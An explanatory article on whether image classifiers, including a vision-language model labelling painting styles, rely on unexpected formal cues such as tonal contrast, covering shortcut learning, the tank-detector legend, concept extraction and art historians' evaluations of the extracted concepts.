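# Image classifiers that rely on formal visual properties such as tonal contrast

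## Tonal contrast, image features and the problem of the unexpected cue

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, correctly classified a painting by John Singer Sargent as Realist. The art historians who reviewed the result initially thought the learned concept most active for the painting was irrelevant. They then noticed that the concept's example images had contrasts of light and dark similar to the painting's.

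The case comes from the first version of *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), by Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and art historians, mostly at Columbia University. In work of this kind, a learned concept is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it turns an image into an answer). Researchers present a concept to people by showing them the image patches that activate it most.

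Image classifiers can reach the right category using properties that specialists would not have named. Such a property is sometimes an accident of the training images, and the model then fails on images that lack it, but it may also be a real regularity that specialists do not use. An accuracy score cannot distinguish these cases because it counts correct answers equally, whichever kind of property produced them.

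### Classifiers, features and the parts of a picture

An image classifier assigns each image to one category from a list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, large sets of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs for example images match their known labels. A vision-language model becomes a classifier when the prompt lists the permitted answers. For early modern paintings, the Columbia team listed Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism.

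Nobody writes down rules for telling these styles apart, so the model has to rely on features. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to make a prediction, such as a ship, the grain of a brushstroke or the average brightness of the canvas. Some features have no everyday name, such as fine patterns in the pixels that people can barely see.

Art historians instead distinguish between a picture's form, content and style. Form is how the work looks, including its contours, scale, colour, tone and texture. Content is what the work represents, means or communicates. Style groups artworks historically by their intrinsic qualities, drawing on both form and content. In one example from Limpijankit and colleagues, the model labelled a black-and-white engraving crowded with figures and monsters as Northern Renaissance. The monsters are content and the dense crosshatching is form,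 and both can count towards the style. The researchers call style a messy concept and acknowledge that scholars often question its value for art history, though it remains central to research and teaching.

Tonal contrast is a formal property, and art historians already examine tone. This makes the Sargent case harder to dismiss than that of a classifier that relies on a watermark or a date stamp.

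### Measuring tonal contrast

Tonal contrast is the difference in lightness between parts of an image. Lightness is a perception and is not proportional to the amount of light. A surface that sends twice as much light to the eye looks only modestly lighter. Common measures of tonal contrast use luminance, the physical amount of light, or pixel values in its place. On the scale used below, 0 is black and 1 is white.

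RMS contrast (for "root mean square") is the standard deviation of luminance. For N pixels with luminances L₁ to L_N and mean L̄:

RMS contrast = √[ ((L₁ − L̄)² + … + (L_N − L̄)²) / N ]

Michelson contrast uses only the brightest and the darkest values:

Michelson contrast = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

A stark patch of four pixels with luminances 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.5. Every pixel lies 0.4 from the mean, so each squared deviation is 0.16, and the square root of their average, the RMS contrast, is 0.4. The Michelson contrast is 0.8 divided by 1.0, or 0.8. A soft patch with luminances 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 has the same mean, but every pixel lies only 0.1 from it. Its RMS contrast is 0.1 and its Michelson contrast is 0.2.

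Both measures rank the stark patch above the soft one, but they rank a third patch differently. This patch has 100 pixels and is almost uniformly grey, with one dark speck and one bright speck.

| Patch | Mean luminance | RMS contrast | Michelson contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Soft: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Specks: 98 pixels at 0.5, one at 0.1, one at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

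Michelson contrast gives the speckled patch the same score as the stark one, although most viewers would call the speckled patch flat. Moulden, Kingdom and Gatley (1990), in *The standard deviation of luminance as a metric for contrast*, consider Michelson's formula excellent for regular patterns such as gratings but unsuitable for isolated elements such as a single bar. The formula also distinguishes poorly between photographs, because almost any photograph contains something near black and something near white. In the natural images from *Low-Level Contrast Statistics of Natural Images Can Modulate the Frequency*, Michelson contrast averaged 99%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. RMS contrast ranged from 0.12 to 1.62 for the same images, so it did distinguish between them.

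The value of 1.62 falls outside the 0 to 1 scale because that study divides the standard deviation by the mean luminance. Under this convention, the stark patch would score 0.8 and the soft patch 0.2. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* instead first divides every pixel by the largest value in the image, which would raise the soft patch from 0.1 to about 0.17. Contrast figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same scaling.

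RMS contrast ignores where the light and dark areas are, so a canvas with a black left half and a white right half scores the same as a chessboard. Peli (1990), in *Contrast in complex images*, objected to any single value for a whole picture because perceived contrast can vary greatly from one part to another. He proposed a local measure that also takes account of the fineness of detail. *Perception of global image contrast involves transparent spatial filtering* suggests that overall impressions of contrast depend on how the visual system combines and suppresses local contrasts, not on RMS contrast. An art historian who sees "the same contrast" in two paintings may well mean a similar arrangement of light and shade, which neither formula measures.

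### Shortcuts, spurious features and distribution shift

If nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they group many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". The problem is older, and they list dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect among its earlier names, the latter after a horse whose apparent arithmetic relied on cues from its questioners. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) also use the term broadly in *Be Persistent*, where they see traces of shortcut learning in poor generalisation, vulnerability to adversarial inputs and bias towards majority groups.

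Three terms recur in this literature. A spurious feature, such as grass in the cow example, predicts the category in the training data but is not properly tied to it, though researchers disagree about what "properly" should mean. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as "grass, therefore cow", that works on data like the training data but fails under a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

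A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The trained network did very well on new pictures with the same placement. When the researchers controlled for position, it did no better than random guessing, so it had been using position.

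Developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both the training and test sets. All three rules can then score equally well. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish them. For example, the position rule fails when the positions are shuffled, and the pixel count fails when the sizes vary.

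Counting white pixels is a crude way of measuring how bright a picture is. The same rule appears in machine learning's best-known cautionary tale.

### The tank detector

In the usual version of the story, an army wants a neural network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph woods with and without tanks, train the network on some of the pictures, and find that it classifies the rest correctly. But it does no better than chance on a new set of photographs. A team member eventually notices that the original tank pictures were all taken on a sunny day and the pictures of empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright photographs from dim ones.

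The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be the source of the story. In a February 2013 email to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker explained how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone went on to check this.

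Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011, with later additions), reproduces the email and concludes that the events of the popular version probably never happened. He searched for years without finding a primary source. Writers cite one another, and their citations go back no further than a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, who called the story a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without that qualification.

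The retellings also contradict one another on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. The sunny photographs show tanks in some versions and empty woods in others. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons.

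Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, in 1962–63. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and neither his recollection nor the 1964 paper on the system mentions a failure like the one in the legend. The preprocessing also makes it unlikely that the network relied on overall brightness. It applied a Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours, and a 1962 project report noted that this step removes the absolute level of brightness.

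This is good evidence against the legend if Fredkin was in fact listening to a talk about Kanal's network. But Branwen inferred that he was, and no search of published papers can show what the classified reports contain. We can be reasonably confident only that someone in the audience asked a question, which was reported from memory fifty years later, and that people turned it into an experimental result as they repeated the story.

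Image classifiers can learn cues that their designers did not expect. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs of specimens in alcohol. Student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so the bubbles could indicate the class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

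The tank story needs care as an example of tonal contrast because the cue differs between versions. Fredkin's hypothetical rule responds to total light, so it could not distinguish the stark and soft patches above, which have the same mean luminance. In the 1992 article, the network separates woods with shadows from woods without, which is much closer to contrast. Adjusting every photograph to the same average brightness would defeat Fredkin's rule but would not remove the shadows.

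### Two readings of an unexpected cue

The shortcut explanation for the Sargent is that strong light-dark contrast happened to accompany the label "Realism" in the training images. The choice of painters in the collection, or the way the canvases were photographed, might have caused this. Testing the model on Realist paintings in soft tones, or on new reproductions of the same works, would then show that it relies on contrast. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain its results.

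The other reading is that the contrast is part of how many Realist painters handled light, and that the model uses a regularity which historians can see once they look for it but do not normally use to name the style. Dreyfus and Dreyfus allowed for something like this even in the tank case, writing that when a network makes an unexpected association, one could equally say that it had been "acting on a different definition of 'type'" all along. Geirhos and colleagues accept that matching human decision rules is not always the aim, since in medicine people may want a system that outperforms humans.

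Limpijankit and colleagues write that where the model and experts diverged, the model seemed to pick up cues that are "predictively useful" but lie outside conventional art-historical categories. That description fits both readings, because a shortcut is also predictively useful as long as the data stay the same.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the researchers controlled for odour. The experiment failed as a study of colour vision, although the rats had found their way through the maze perfectly well. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

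Nobody disputes which images show tanks, but the art historians on the Columbia project reported that Realism and Romanticism overlap in the dataset and have no clear boundary. To test the contrast cue on new paintings, researchers would first need some agreement about which of them are Realist.

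## How visual features are extracted from a model, and how far the results can be trusted

Even if people agreed on the labels, researchers would still have to show that the model responded to contrast in the Sargent and that this response affected its answer. These claims need different evidence, because part of a network can respond to contrast without affecting the output. Limpijankit and colleagues looked for responses by splitting the model's activations into recurring components, then tested the components' influence by removing them and by blurring parts of the images.

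### From paintings to 128 concepts

The main model in the study is Qwen3, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It named the right style for 71% of the early modern paintings but only 58% of the Realist ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right for 69% of the early modern paintings. The researchers took 2,500 paintings from WikiArt, an online collection, with equal numbers from the five styles. They cut each painting into a 4 by 4 grid, showed the model each of the resulting 40,000 patches as a separate picture, and asked for its style.

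Patches make concepts easier to describe, because a patch may hold only a sleeve or a piece of sky. But each patch leaves out the rest of the canvas, so a patch concept can capture the contrast between a white cuff and a black coat, though not a composition with a bright left half and a dark right half.

The researchers recorded the activations at the point where the model was about to produce the first piece of the style's name. They did this at one chosen layer, a layer being one of the successive stages of a network's computation. Each patch yields a column of d numbers. The columns for all n patches, side by side, form a matrix Z with d rows and n columns, which the researchers approximated as the product of two other matrices:

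Z ≈ UV

U has d rows and K columns, and each column is the direction of one learned concept. V has K rows and n columns, and the entry in row k and column i is the activation of concept k in patch i. The researchers set K to 128 in advance.

Suppose the model had only two activations per patch and K were 2, with concept directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A patch with activations (5.2, 1.6) is then exactly 4 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, so its column in V is (4, 2).

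Many pairs of matrices would fit Z about equally well. The method selects a pair by minimising

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁

while keeping every number in V at zero or above and every column of U no longer than 1. The left-hand term adds up the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term adds up all the concept activations, and λ sets how heavily they count, which pushes the method to explain each patch with few concepts. Without the limit on length, the method could dodge this penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

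Because V has no negative numbers, concepts can only add to one another. U may contain negative numbers, which is why the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

At layer 30, 128 concepts reconstructed the activations with a relative squared error of about 5%. With 512 concepts, the error fell to about 3%, but art historians would have had four times as many concepts to inspect. The choice of 128 was therefore a practical compromise, not a count of the visual properties that Qwen3 represents. More concepts might have separated light and shade from the objects that usually accompany them.

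The average patch had about 29 concepts with activations above zero, most of them weak. The researchers counted a concept as active only if its activation was in the top tenth of non-zero values, which left about three per patch.

The factorisation produces unnamed directions, so art historians named the concepts from the patches that activated them most strongly. The researchers also tried automatic labels by having GPT-5.2 describe the patches and summarise the descriptions. For concept 53, the historians wrote "no discernible correlation; human figures", while the automatic label included "moody chiaroscuro" (chiaroscuro is strong modelling in light and shade) and "strong backlighting". The researchers had explicitly asked GPT-5.2 about light, shadow and the tone of the colours, so tonal words in such a label are weak evidence that the concept concerns tone. They recommend automatic labels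 only for concepts that people find coherent.

### Predicting the model's answer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Here it gives each concept a weight for each style, multiplies the activations by the weights, and picks the style with the highest total. Limpijankit and colleagues trained it to predict the style Qwen3 would name, whether or not that style was correct. Using activations from the later layers, the probe matched Qwen3's answer on 95% of new patches. When the researchers replaced each activation with a 1 for active or a 0 for inactive, it still matched on 85%.

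The concepts therefore keep most of the information needed to reproduce the answer. But the 95% result is weaker evidence about the individual concepts than it seems, because a factorisation with only eight concepts reached 89%, and eight concepts can hardly separate the visual properties of five centuries of painting. The on-off version is more informative, since its accuracy rose from 59% with eight concepts to 78% with 64 and 85% with 128.

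Using the late layer also makes the task easier, because activations there are close to the output and the researchers recorded them just as the model was about to answer. In Llava-1.5, a weaker model in the same study, even the early layers were sometimes enough for accurate prediction, probably because the model named the same styles for nearly every picture.

A probe score cannot show that a model uses a concept. Suppose the Realist paintings in a collection tend to show farm workers and have strong contrast. A model might identify the style from the workers alone, even if its activations also encode the contrast. A probe could then predict the model's answer from the contrast, although removing the contrast would not change that answer.

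### Subtracting a concept

To test for use, the researchers changed the activations and let the rest of the network run. In the first version of the paper, they replaced the activations h at the end of the prompt with

h − α·a·v

where v is the concept's direction, a is its activation in that image, and α is a dial. Setting α to 1 removes the concept completely, 0.5 removes half of it, and a negative value strengthens it. The researchers then compared the model's scores for the five styles before and after. Since any disturbance will shift the scores somewhat, they measured each effect against the effects of 10 random directions of the same size.

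Removing a concept lowered the score of 1.14 styles on average and tended to raise the others, so most concepts supported a single style. For example, concept nine, which the paper describes as "human figures, drapery, and chiaroscuro", supported Baroque. The effects grew almost in proportion to α. Concepts with larger probe weights for a style tended to have larger effects on its score. The rank correlation between weight and effect ranged from −0.50 to −0.83 across styles, and is negative because removal lowers the score. The second version of the paper reports −0.714 for a similar test on single patches that the model had classified correctly.

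This is much better evidence than a probe score that the network uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the visual property people see in its patches. A direction taken from a late layer, just before the answer, may partly represent the answer itself. Subtracting it would then lower the score for Baroque whatever the painting looked like. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because most of them will miss everything the network relies on.

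Concept nine shows the difficulty for tone in particular. Its direction combines people, cloth and lighting, and subtraction removes all of them together.

### Blurring parts of the picture

The second version adds a test on the images themselves. The researchers blurred four of a painting's sixteen patches, choosing those that corresponded to the concepts behind the predicted style. In one example labelled "Romanticism", these patches held a ship, blue water and birds. For comparison, they blurred random patches from the whole picture, which could include some of the same ones, and random patches from the rest of the picture.

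If the model's confidence fell more under the targeted blur than under the random ones, that would show that the targeted regions matter more to its answer. This test would address the question more directly than subtraction does, because it concerns parts of a picture that anyone can look at. But the result would depend on what the patches contain. Blurring a ship destroys more information than blurring an empty sky, and random patches drawn only from the rest of the picture may well be emptier than the targeted ones.

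Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which removes both fine detail and local contrast. A strong blur turns a fine chessboard with luminances of 0.1 and 0.9 into a uniform grey of 0.5, reducing its RMS contrast from 0.4 to 0. But a patch that is dark on one side and light on the other keeps most of its contrast and loses only the sharp edge. In a painting of a ship, blurring also removes the rigging and the brushstrokes. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause could be the missing ship, the missing texture or the weaker contrast. Only an experiment that changes contrast while leaving the outlines alone could separate them.

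*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an alternative to blurring. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, turns each small square of a picture into a list of numbers called a token. Removing one token at a time and rerunning the model shows which squares affect the prediction, without adding a blurred area to the picture. The study applies this method to breast masses in medical images. It treats important squares outside the box around the labelled object as a sign of a spurious correlation. This test does not work for style, which cannot be boxed, or for tone, which runs through the whole picture.

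### From patches back to whole paintings

The historians in the study judged whole paintings, so the researchers had to connect patch concepts with full images. Applying the concepts directly worked badly because too many were active at once, and some were active for nearly every painting. The researchers attribute this to the difference between small, simple patches and full-resolution works.

They instead ran a separate factorisation on whole images and counted how often each patch concept occurred together with each image concept. A painting counted as containing a patch concept if any of its sixteen patches did. The versions of the paper differ in how they rank the matches. The first uses conditional probability, P(patch concept | image concept), which is the share of paintings with the image concept that also contain the patch concept. The second uses pointwise mutual information, or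 PMI, which compares that share with how common the patch concept is overall:

PMI = log₂ [ P(patch concept | image concept) / P(patch concept) ]

Suppose a collection has 1,000 paintings and 100 of them share an image concept, roughly "ships at sea". The figures below are invented.

| Patch concept | Paintings with it, of all 1,000 | Paintings with it, of the 100 | Conditional probability | PMI |
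|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong light-dark contrast | 800 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Ship's rigging | 50 | 30 | 0.30 | 2.58 |
| Rainbow | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.32 |

Conditional probability ranks contrast first, although contrast is almost as common in the rest of the collection. PMI ranks it last and moves the rainbow to first place because of one painting. A formal property found in most pictures will therefore rank high in the first version and low in the second, even though the model is the same.

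Both rankings also describe groups of paintings rather than individual ones. In the second version's example, *The Temptation of St. Anthony* by David Teniers II, the researchers note that one of the matched patch concepts does not appear in the picture. The Sargent case comes from the first version, so its contrast concept may rank high partly because it is common across the collection.

### What the strongest examples leave out

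People see only a small part of what activates a concept. With about three active concepts per patch, each of the 128 concepts is active in roughly 900 of the 40,000 patches on average, but the historians saw only the top 24. A painting can activate a concept much more weakly than those examples do, and it may not resemble them in the way a viewer would expect.

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit in a network responds as strongly as possible. Many researchers read the resulting picture as an image of what the unit detects, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such pictures can be completely misleading.

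Researchers added a small circuit to a standard image network. The circuit detected whether the input was a natural image or an artificial visualisation, and sent each type along a different path. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they scrambled the visualisations of the entire last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer look nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

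Such tampering is unlikely in an art-history project, so the test on an unmodified network matters more here. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the activations it produced resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated objects did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

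Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest responses does not guarantee a better prediction of its response to other inputs than guessing the midpoint. For example, a unit that detects ships and one that detects tonal contrast may both respond most strongly to a black ship against a white sky and least to a blank canvas, so those extremes would not show which unit is which. Their responses to a ship in fog, where there is little tonal contrast, would distinguish them.

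The Columbia concepts use real patches instead of synthetic pictures, and 24 examples provide more information than one. If some of the top patches had strong contrast but no ships, the ship explanation would look weak. But when the top patches share several properties, it is again unclear which one the concept represents. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration, not confirmation, and warn that adding natural examples may not make them reliable.

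### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can check an explanation method properly only if they already know what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted the cue themselves, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

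To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers took images it had placed in other categories, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the category associated with the cue. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and category. They then tested whether common explanation methods could distinguish spurious models from normal ones.

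One family of methods produces heat maps of the pixels that matter most to a model's prediction. These maps highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it too. For the dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. With integrated gradients, the score was 0.79 for models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for models that did not, so the maps would have wrongly suggested that the second group relied on it.

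The team also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested specifically for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It detected the blurred background poorly, even when they tested for it specifically. When they did not test for the planted cue, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal a problem.

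In another experiment, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who did not know about possible spurious cues never conclusively rejected the spurious models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2. The group that saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4.

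The blurred background is the cue most like tonal contrast, because it is a change in how the picture looks rather than an object in it. It was also the cue that the methods missed even when the researchers knew about it. This result does not apply directly to the Columbia study, whose method finds concepts without users suggesting them. But someone must still recognise what the patches have in common, as the historians eventually did with the Sargent.

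*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare very different explanation methods when the spurious cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective after all.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on extracting features uses sparse autoencoders, which have the same basic aim as the Columbia factorisation. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that splits these mixed activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formula for its encoder:

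E(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the model's activations, W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the features, like the concepts in V, are never negative. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the feature directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. These dictionaries usually contain more directions than x has numbers, so they can represent much finer distinctions than 128 concepts can.

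Researchers developed the method mainly for language models and have since tried it widely on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied it to image encoders, a vision-language model and an image generator. The features helped steer generated images and performed competitively on data unlike the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score, based on human judgement, for how specifically a feature responds to one thing. It also reports that changing a feature can make a model recognise or ignore a particular concept.

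A feature can respond to only one thing and still be the wrong explanation of a prediction. Checking what a feature represents is also hard. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that measures of a dictionary's structure transfer easily from text to images, but tests of what its features mean do not, and that complex images lack reliable reference answers for such tests. Paintings are especially hard because there is no agreed threshold even for what counts as "chiaroscuro".

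Other studies look for spurious features by tracing how features feed into one another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a "freight car" feature drew on an earlier feature for graffiti. The study then switched off the graffiti feature to test whether the model became less dependent on it, using the same logic as subtracting a concept.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by flagging features that the model relies on heavily but that rarely occur with the category in an unbiased setting. Without anyone inspecting the images, the method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, consistent with earlier findings. Applying it to the Sargent would require an unbiased collection of Realist paintings. If strong contrast were also common in that collection, the method would not flag it, but critics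 could still object that the collection favoured certain painters.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

A model that groups paintings by light and shade, where historians look first at the subject, would fit a broader difference between networks and people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a task in which the participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the odd one out. The researchers had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects. They simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, by treating the two pictures with the most similar activations as the pair and the third as the odd one out.

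The researchers derived non-negative dimensions from each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network, that predicted the answers. Raters then looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether it was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food" or "technology"), mixed or unclear. People relied mainly on semantic dimensions, while the network relied much more on visual and mixed ones, as did four other networks.

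The study tested VGG-16, an object classifier rather than a vision-language model, on photographs of everyday things. Its results therefore cannot show how Qwen3 processes a Sargent painting, but they do make a grouping by formal properties less surprising.

The same study also gives a reason to doubt simple interpretations of the network's dimensions. Mahner and colleagues checked the dimensions with heat maps, with generated images that scored highly on a dimension, and by altering colour, shape and background. The checks largely supported the labels people had given. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, they found substantial differences, and the network's dimensions were not as consistent as a true "round" or "food" dimension should be.

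In a later study, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. Participants labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions. They judged 78% of the dimensions that recurred least to be neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. The model-specific dimensions that people could interpret tended to reflect low-level visual properties.

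How widely a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to a model's overall pattern of similarities (correlation 0.08). Dimensions that people cannot name may therefore contribute as much as those with obvious labels, at least when these models group photographs of objects.

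## What art experts concluded about the features models use

Art historians understood most of the 128 concepts that Limpijankit and colleagues extracted from Qwen3. It was harder to judge whether those concepts were good reasons for calling a painting Baroque or Realist, and the historians' verdict on this changed considerably between the two versions of the paper. Only a few of their judgements mention tonal contrast, including the one about the Sargent painting.

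### Rating the concepts

Six art historians from the research team, both graduate students and faculty, judged the concepts. Three of them rated each concept without seeing the automatic labels. They looked at the 24 patches that activated the concept most, wrote up to three short labels for what the patches had in common, and scored from 1 to 5 how well the patches belonged together.

Of the 128 concepts, 14 received a score of 1, 21 a 2, 33 a 3, 43 a 4 and 17 a 5. With 3 as the pass mark, 93 concepts (73%) were coherent, a figure that both versions of the paper give. But a 3 meant only that the patches had "some shared elements", which is true of many groups of old paintings. Sixty concepts (47%) received a 4 or 5.

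The historians also disagreed with one another a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha measures this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that random scoring would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it was 0.52, so the historians disagreed about half as much as random raters would have. The researchers call this moderate agreement. All the raters belonged to the project, and outside historians might have scored the concepts differently.

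The sample labels in the instructions included a soft pastel palette and a strong spotlight on a figure against a dark background, so the historians knew that light and colour were acceptable answers. If they did not mention contrast in a set of patches, it was probably not because they thought they should name only objects.

One historian then sorted the concepts by whether their patches mainly shared form, content or style. Most were sorted under form or content, but usually the patches shared more than one of the three. In concept 111, for example, every top patch was Rococo, but most also showed details of women. Style was the largest group among the 32 concepts that the researchers extracted from whole images. Style concepts explain little, because the fact that a group of pictures all look Rococo is not a reason for calling another picture Rococo.

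### Labels that mention light and dark

GPT-5.2 reported chiaroscuro in concept 53, where the historians found no common thread. The historians may have missed a regularity, in which case concept 53 would resemble the Sargent case on a smaller scale. Limpijankit and colleagues instead treat the label as an error in which GPT-5.2 gave too much detail. That is a reasonable default, since GPT-5.2 was asked about light, but comparing the luminance of the 24 patches with that of random patches would show whether they are unusual in tone.

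The historians did not mention contrast, but they may respond to it without using the word. They labelled Concept 13 "hazy soft skies; loose impressionistic brushwork", while GPT-5.2's automatic label included low contrast, muted tones and soft gradients. These labels largely agree, because a hazy sky has little tonal contrast.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare four automatic labelling methods, using the historians' labels as the reference. The method that produced the labels above won 92% of its comparisons. But GPT-5.4 was judging the work of another OpenAI model, and a method can outperform the other three without producing accurate labels.

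In *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, Walton and Harth (2026) took their labels from museum texts instead. They trained a vision transformer on 39,353 museum paintings and split its activations into 1,000 recurring features. For each feature, language models read the titles and descriptions of the 40 closest paintings and kept a stylistic claim only if it appeared for several of those paintings.

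This ties the labels to what curators wrote, but it is similarly biased towards formal vocabulary. Under the instructions, passages about light, colour and modelling scored high and passages about narrative scored low. The system's description of René Magritte's *The Treachery of Images*, a pipe on a plain ground, compares the pipe to motifs that stand out through "controlled chiaroscuro". The same caution therefore applies to the tonal words in the system's descriptions.

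### Relevance to the style

A coherent concept may still be a poor reason for a particular answer. In the second version of their paper, Limpijankit and colleagues had six historians examine 50 paintings, ten from each style. Qwen3 had correctly classified seven of the ten paintings in each style, in line with its overall accuracy.

The historians first saw each painting by itself and named its style, which they could not change later. They then saw three concepts. The researchers' method had associated one or two of these with the painting, and the rest were random concepts that were not active in it. Without knowing which were which, the historians judged whether each concept was reflected in the painting and how relevant it was to the style they had named. After learning the model's answer, they also judged how relevant each concept was to that answer.

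| Majority judgement | Associated concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not reflected in the painting | 17% | 70% |
| Irrelevant to the model's answer | 29% | over 90% |
| Irrelevant to the historians' own answer | 33% | over 90% |

The random concepts are a baseline, since people can find almost any concept plausible if they expect it to be. The large gap between the columns shows that the historians did not simply accept whatever they saw. It also shows that the concepts they accepted would have been sensible reasons for Qwen3's answers, but not that Qwen3 used them.

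The historians judged 22 of the 75 associated concepts irrelevant to the model's answer, but only 13 absent from the painting. At least nine concepts, or 12%, were therefore unexpected cues, present in the painting but irrelevant to its style in the historians' view. The contrast in the Sargent would have belonged to this group before the historians reconsidered it. The test cannot distinguish any shortcuts in this group from real regularities that historians do not use.

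### Why the result changed between versions

In the first version, the historians rejected far fewer of the associated concepts.

| | First version (March 2026) | Second version (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Historians | 5 | 6 |
| Ranking of patch concepts | Conditional probability | PMI |
| Associated concepts judged | 80 | 75 |
| Irrelevant to the model's answer | 8 (10%) | 22 (29%) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions. If we treat the concepts as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 19% for the first version and from about 20% to 40% for the second. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because several concepts came from the same painting and the same historians judged them all.

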